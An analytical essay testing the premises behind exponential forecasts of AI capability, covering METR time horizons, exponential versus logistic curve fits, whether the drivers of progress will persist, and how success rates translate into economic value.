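People mostly care about charts of AI progress because of what they infer from them. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, begin with a trend in which the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every seven months. They conclude that models become over three times as capable each year and will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The multiplication is right, since six years contain 10.3 doublings, a factor of about 1,250. But a conclusion about the world needs five premises:

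1. The metric tracks the ability that matters.
2. Equal steps on the metric are equal gains in that ability.
3. The measurements fit an exponential better than other curves.
4. The causes of the trend will persist.
5. Practical value follows from the ability.

### From task length to ability

Many forecasters rely on METR's time horizon for the first premise. Witkin quotes the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, as calling the time horizon the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AIs. The usual objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR scored its longer tasks for messiness on a 16-point scale. They averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found fairly similar trends for its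 tidier and messier tasks, but that comparison included no tasks as messy as research.

AI could also improve more slowly at messy work. Second Thoughts compares AI to manufactured goods, whose costs fall as production grows, but more slowly for wind turbines than for transistors. A similar difference is plausible in AI. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on feedback about its results, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America explains that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. If task length started equal but doubled every four months for tidy work and every eight for messy work, it would be 8 times as great for tidy work after two years and 64 times as great after four.

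Success on real two-to-four-hour research assignments at OpenAI doubled between March and October 2026, which is the best evidence that progress is not confined to benchmarks. This supports the first premise for the technical side of AI research. METR has tested work that depends on judgment at only one date, so there is no trend to examine there yet.

In their second premise, O'Neill and colleagues move from longer tasks to greater capability. As they point out, each doubling in an exponential series adds as much as all the growth before it. Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. If hours of task length were units of capability, those two months would have brought as much progress as the whole previous history of computing, which few people would accept. If each doubling counts as an equal step instead, capability has grown steadily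 rather than exponentially.

A defender of the exponential argument can give up this premise and keep most of the conclusion, because longer tasks may be valuable to employers whether or not "twice as capable" means anything. The claim then becomes "tasks 1,000 times as long" instead of "1,000 times as capable". But if the horizon doubles every seven months, it would grow from one work week to about 24 years in six years. Second Thoughts observes that most jobs don't require planning or carrying out work over more than a month, so much of that growth might make little difference to an employer.

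### Exponential and logistic curves

A logistic curve is an S-curve that starts out like an exponential and slows as it nears a ceiling. In the next table, task length starts at one minute and at first doubles every period. In one column it keeps growing exponentially, and in the other two it follows logistic curves with different ceilings.

| Periods | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 minutes | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 minutes |
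|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

After six periods and a 60-fold increase, even the lower logistic curve is only 6% below the exponential. If *E* is the exponential and *K* the ceiling, the logistic curve is *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)/*E*), and the percentage by which it falls below *E* is almost exactly the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. It is therefore about 6% below the exponential at 6% of the ceiling, and about half as high as the exponential at half the ceiling. METR's interval for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so a single measurement with that much uncertainty could not reveal a twofold shortfall. An observer who relied on one might miss the slowdown until the curve was halfway to its ceiling.

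A series of models shows levelling off earlier, because doubling times lengthen as a logistic curve rises. At a quarter of the ceiling, the doubling time is already a third longer than at the start. METR's doubling times have become shorter since 2023, which is good evidence that task length is not close to the top of a single logistic curve, but doesn't rule out a much higher ceiling.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as an exponential. METR had reported that an exponential explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and that a logistic curve would reach its inflection point, where growth is fastest, only far in the future. Ge and colleagues refitted the results of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that the inflection point had already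 passed.

They also built a model with separate curves for two technologies:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning).

"Base" is the ability a model has without step-by-step reasoning, and "reasoning" is zero for models not trained to reason step by step. Each follows its own curve over time. The idea is that base ability grew rapidly with data and model size, then slowed because further scaling was too expensive. Reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024, then kept the total rising.

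| Curve | Mean squared error | Inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 6 June 2025 |
| Two-part, logistic | 204 | Base: 21 November 2024; reasoning: 6 June 2026 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | None |
| Two-part, flexible | 512 | Not reported |
| Two-part, exponential | 2,875 | None |

The errors in the table favour the logistic curves, but they depend on how errors are weighted. Ge and colleagues squared the errors in the horizon itself. A curve that misses a 160-minute horizon by 40 minutes adds 1,600 to the total, while one that predicts eight minutes for a four-minute horizon adds 16, despite being off by a factor of two. The latest few models therefore determine almost the whole result. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair, and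 that their two-part model has more adjustable parameters.

They also prove that a product of several logistic curves with staggered inflection points grows exponentially, then more slowly, and finally levels off. In this simplified version the growth rate can only fall, because on a logarithmic chart each curve adds a constant slope before its inflection point and almost none afterwards. If three curves each add a slope of 1, their product has a slope of 3, then 2, then 1, then 0. METR's line, however, has become steeper. The paper's fitted version can produce that steepening because it applies its reasoning component only to models trained to reason.

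Both forecasts can be checked against results published since February 2026. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The single curve's inflection point was in June, so its ceiling can hardly have been much above four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a horizon of 4.8 hours on METR's original tasks, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on the revised ones.

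The two-part model matched METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then predicted a plateau. Its two parts, base ability and reasoning, could each multiply the horizon by less than two after passing their inflection points. Reasoning passed its inflection point in June and base ability much earlier, so growth after early July had to stay below fourfold. METR's trend, which doubles every seven months, rises from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025 to about five hours in July 2026, so the plateau had to be below about 20 hours.

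The November update by Kinniment and colleagues reports task lengths well past that limit, so the predicted slowdown did not happen on schedule. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's account of the update, in which recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and task length still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR had changed its tasks, so the comparison is inexact, but 40 hours is twice the highest plateau the slowdown model allows.

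The old exponential trend also predicted poorly, because it was too low. According to Cotra, the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Her higher forecast gave only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. In January, METR had noted that the trend since 2019 looked slightly less straight with its revised estimates, which is consistent with an upward bend. So far, the measurements support exponential growth with a shortened doubling time more than they support a plateau or a constant rate since 2019.

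Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. Their predicted dates were wrong, but their general idea could still be right, because continued growth can always be explained by adding a third logistic curve for the next breakthrough. This makes the idea hard to refute, but it also shows that the right question is whether there will be more breakthroughs as large as reasoning.

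### Whether the causes will last

Several causes of recent progress could run out. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold a year while total compute grows fourfold, it will use nearly all the compute after five years. From then on, it can grow only as fast as the total. Large training runs can also bring forward progress that would have come later. Todd noted that Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger, and the company could not keep repeating such an increase. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, credits much of the recent gain to added tools, such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers, and doubts that they will help as much outside fields like coding.

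Bengio and colleagues point out that the improvements of 2025 came largely without larger training runs. They infer that developers still have clever techniques to find, and that capabilities are more likely to keep improving than to plateau. The inference is sensible, but it rests on one success and doesn't show when the next technique will arrive.

Infobae reports that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR added that its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times and that it was not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these obstacles, according to thezvi, so outsiders cannot judge it. Even if the finding is correct, it supports extrapolating for only one year, while O'Neill and colleagues extrapolate for six.

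The cause of the latest acceleration also affects how long it will last. If AI's own contribution to research is the main cause, as METR guesses, better models could sustain it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. In that case, it depends on continued investment. Todd reports that rental prices for computing power, which used to fall by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months. This rise is consistent with the acceleration fading or lasting. More expensive chips limit what developers can train, but customers may be bidding for them because the models have become more useful.

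Some forecasters expect growth faster than exponential because, as Todd explains, an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage several months. A reader replied that people don't work like this, since a junior programmer who can deliver a major feature in a few weeks may still be unable to guide a project of a million lines of code for years. AI might differ from people in this respect, but being able to complete long tasks doesn't by itself imply being able to complete much longer ones.

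Todd also proposed a test in advance, under which an 80% horizon of about six hours for Claude Mythos would mean six months of progress in two. METR's data file lists 3.1 hours for an early version, about one doubling less. At METR's rate a doubling takes a little over four months, so that version showed about two months of progress in two, which is roughly on trend. Stronger evidence of acceleration came later, from Anthropic's unreleased models.

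### What an improvement is worth

The last premise is that practical value follows, and whether it does depends on the job. Suppose a bank wants an AI to release payments that nobody will check. Its regulator requires at least 99.9% of the decisions to be right, so a less reliable system is worth nothing, and one that qualifies is worth $1 million a year. Now suppose a laboratory wants an AI to propose new catalysts. Each proposal costs $100 to produce and test, the test reliably shows whether it works, and each working catalyst is worth $10,000. The laboratory tests 100 proposals a year and profits if more than one of them works.

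The table applies the same improvement to both. Each row multiplies the odds of success by about ten.

| Success rate | Odds of success | Value to the bank | Laboratory's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1:999 | $0 | −$9,000 |
| 1% | 1:99 | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | 1:9 | $0 | $90,000 |
| 50% | 1:1 | $0 | $490,000 |
| 90% | 9:1 | $0 | $890,000 |
| 99% | 99:1 | $0 | $980,000 |
| 99.9% | 999:1 | $1 million | $989,000 |

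Raising the success rate from 1% to 10% makes the laboratory's search profitable, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds less than 1% to the laboratory's profit. The bank gets no benefit from the first improvement and all of its benefit from the second. Marcus's objection to METR's 50% threshold is therefore serious for the bank, but a 50% success rate would serve the laboratory very well.

If the laboratory needs only one catalyst, most of the value comes even earlier. If it makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is about 10% when the success rate is 0.1%, 63% when it is 1%, and over 99.99% when it is 10%. However, the value also depends on how well the test rejects bad proposals. If the test wrongly passes 1% of them, then at a success rate of 1%, about half of the proposals that pass will be bad, compared with 8% at a success rate of 10%.

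METR's trial of the expenditure horizon was a real search of this kind. According to The Decoder, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already cut from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 of labour per 1% speed-up. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. Careful checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which would have cost roughly $2,500 and $3,750 in human labour. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original. The value of the models' work in this trial rose from nothing to a modest amount within a few model generations.

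Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He also wrote that the social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is super-exponential. If both claims are right, each tenfold increase in resources multiplies value by a larger factor than the one before.

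The laboratory's sales fit part of this pattern. They rise tenfold at each of the first two steps, from $1,000 to $10,000 and then $100,000, so equal steps in log-odds produce exponential growth. But they then rise only fivefold, and after that they less than double. No fixed list of jobs can produce super-exponential value for long, because the value of each job is limited. Altman's claim holds only if new and more valuable jobs that only better models can do keep appearing. The accelerating revenue of the leading companies gives the claim some support, though Todd attributes that acceleration to Anthropic's growing share of the total.

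In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They therefore accept much of the exponential argument but deny that value follows quickly. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, which weakens the premise that the usual metrics track what matters.

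Studies of programmers have found that AI increased the amount of code far more than the number of finished releases. AI companies may be less limited by slow adoption, because they can reorganise their own research around the models faster than a hospital or a ministry could. If AI mainly sped up AI research, slow adoption elsewhere would do little to slow AI progress. Small effects on the wider economy would then also be weak evidence that progress in capabilities is slowing.

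### The argument that progress is levelling off

People who think progress is levelling off usually point to shrinking gains in benchmark scores or to users who see little difference between one model and the next. They infer from this that ability is growing more slowly. For scores, the inference holds only if every point represents the same gain in ability. The figures that Bengio and colleagues give for roughly the first ten months of 2025 show how much this assumption matters. The last three columns are calculated from their approximate scores.

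| Benchmark | Start | October 2025 | Gain | Errors removed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 75% | 85% | 10 points | 40% | 1.9 |
| FrontierMath | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 17% | 3.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5% | 25% | 20 points | 21% | 6.3 |

GPQA Diamond had the smallest gain in points and in odds, but the largest relative error reduction. Someone who followed only its score might have concluded that progress was modest, while models were answering five times as many questions correctly as before on a harder benchmark.

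Some results could reveal a real slowdown, though a defender of the argument can object that blaming every flattening curve on the test rules this out. Suppose four successive models score 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5% on a test, and four others score 80%, 90%, 92% and 92.5%. Gains shrink in both series, but the error rate halves each time in the first, while in the second it falls by 50%, then 20%, then 6%. If the answer key is sound, the second series has slowed down by any of the usual measures, and a harder test should confirm it. Longer doubling times or smaller yearly gains on a capability index would also be evidence of a slowdown. For well-specified tasks, doubling times have recently shortened and yearly gains have grown.

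The experience of users who are unimpressed by new models is a different kind of evidence. If earlier models already answered their questions well, they are right that progress has levelled off for them, but it is a mistake to assume the same for people with harder problems. People also often make the reverse mistake, telling these users that they must be benefiting because models can complete longer tasks or score higher on exams.

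The argument about causes has a mixed record, because one method can run out without overall progress slowing. Todd finds it ironic that Epoch AI dates a faster trend from early 2024, when many people were saying that the first stage of training, which uses ordinary text, had hit a wall. Ge and colleagues' account would allow both to be true, with gains in base ability slowing as reasoning became the main source of progress.

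The evidence best fits a narrower version of the argument, that AI is improving quickly at work whose results a program can check and much more slowly at work that needs judgment. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that this difference biases benchmarks, because designers can only score tasks with a clear right answer. The wide range of success rates at OpenAI shows that abilities are uneven even within technical work, but it doesn't show whether the weak areas are also improving more slowly.

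### Choosing a metric for a question

A firm can calculate the success rate it needs before it delegates a task. Let an employee's work on the task cost *w*, the agent *a*, checking the result *c*, and each failure an extra *d* on top of redoing the work. If checking catches every failure, delegation saves money when the success rate exceeds

(*a* + *c* + *d*)/(*w* + *d*).

If an employee costs $1,000, the agent $30, checking $200 and clearing up each failure $300, the threshold is 41%. It rises to 87% if a failure does $5,000 of damage. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks would be high enough in the first case but far too low in the second.

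Forecasts of automated research depend even more on the metric. METR's original paper used tasks that take a person a month, about 167 working hours, as a milestone. The next table shows how long the horizon would take to reach a month from three starting points in 2026, assuming the work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra is its 50% horizon.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | If horizons double every 3.6 months | If they double every 131 days |
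|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon on METR's tasks, about 40 hours | 2.1 | 7 months | 9 months |
| 80% horizon on METR's tasks, 3.1 hours | 5.8 | 21 months | 25 months |
| 80% success on OpenAI's own tasks, about 16 minutes | 9.3 | 33 months | 40 months |

Changing the starting point moves the date by more than two years, while changing the doubling time moves it by at most seven months. The last row also assumes that horizons on OpenAI's own tasks grow as fast as those on METR's, which is uncertain given the company's data. An AI that could complete month-long tasks might still be unable to choose which research to do.

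| Question | Metric | Threshold | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I stop checking? | Error rate per claim on my own work | Cost of checking a claim divided by the extra cost of missing a false one | Rare but very harmful errors, which a small sample will probably miss |
| Should a firm delegate? | Autonomous success rate on the firm's own tasks, with the full cost of each attempt | The formula above; for open-ended improvements, a budget below the expenditure horizon | Failures that look like successes, and changes in the mix of tasks |
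| When will research be automated? | 80% horizon on real research tasks, and the speed of progress compared with an estimate of progress without AI | Month-long projects without help; for AI-driven acceleration, double the speed expected without AI | Judgment, such as the choice of research direction, and evidence that companies keep private |
| Will cheap models catch up? | Accuracy if the job stays the same; task length or tasks per failure if users keep wanting more | The level the job requires, or a set gap behind the leader | A tiny gap in accuracy can hide a large gap in the length of task completed |
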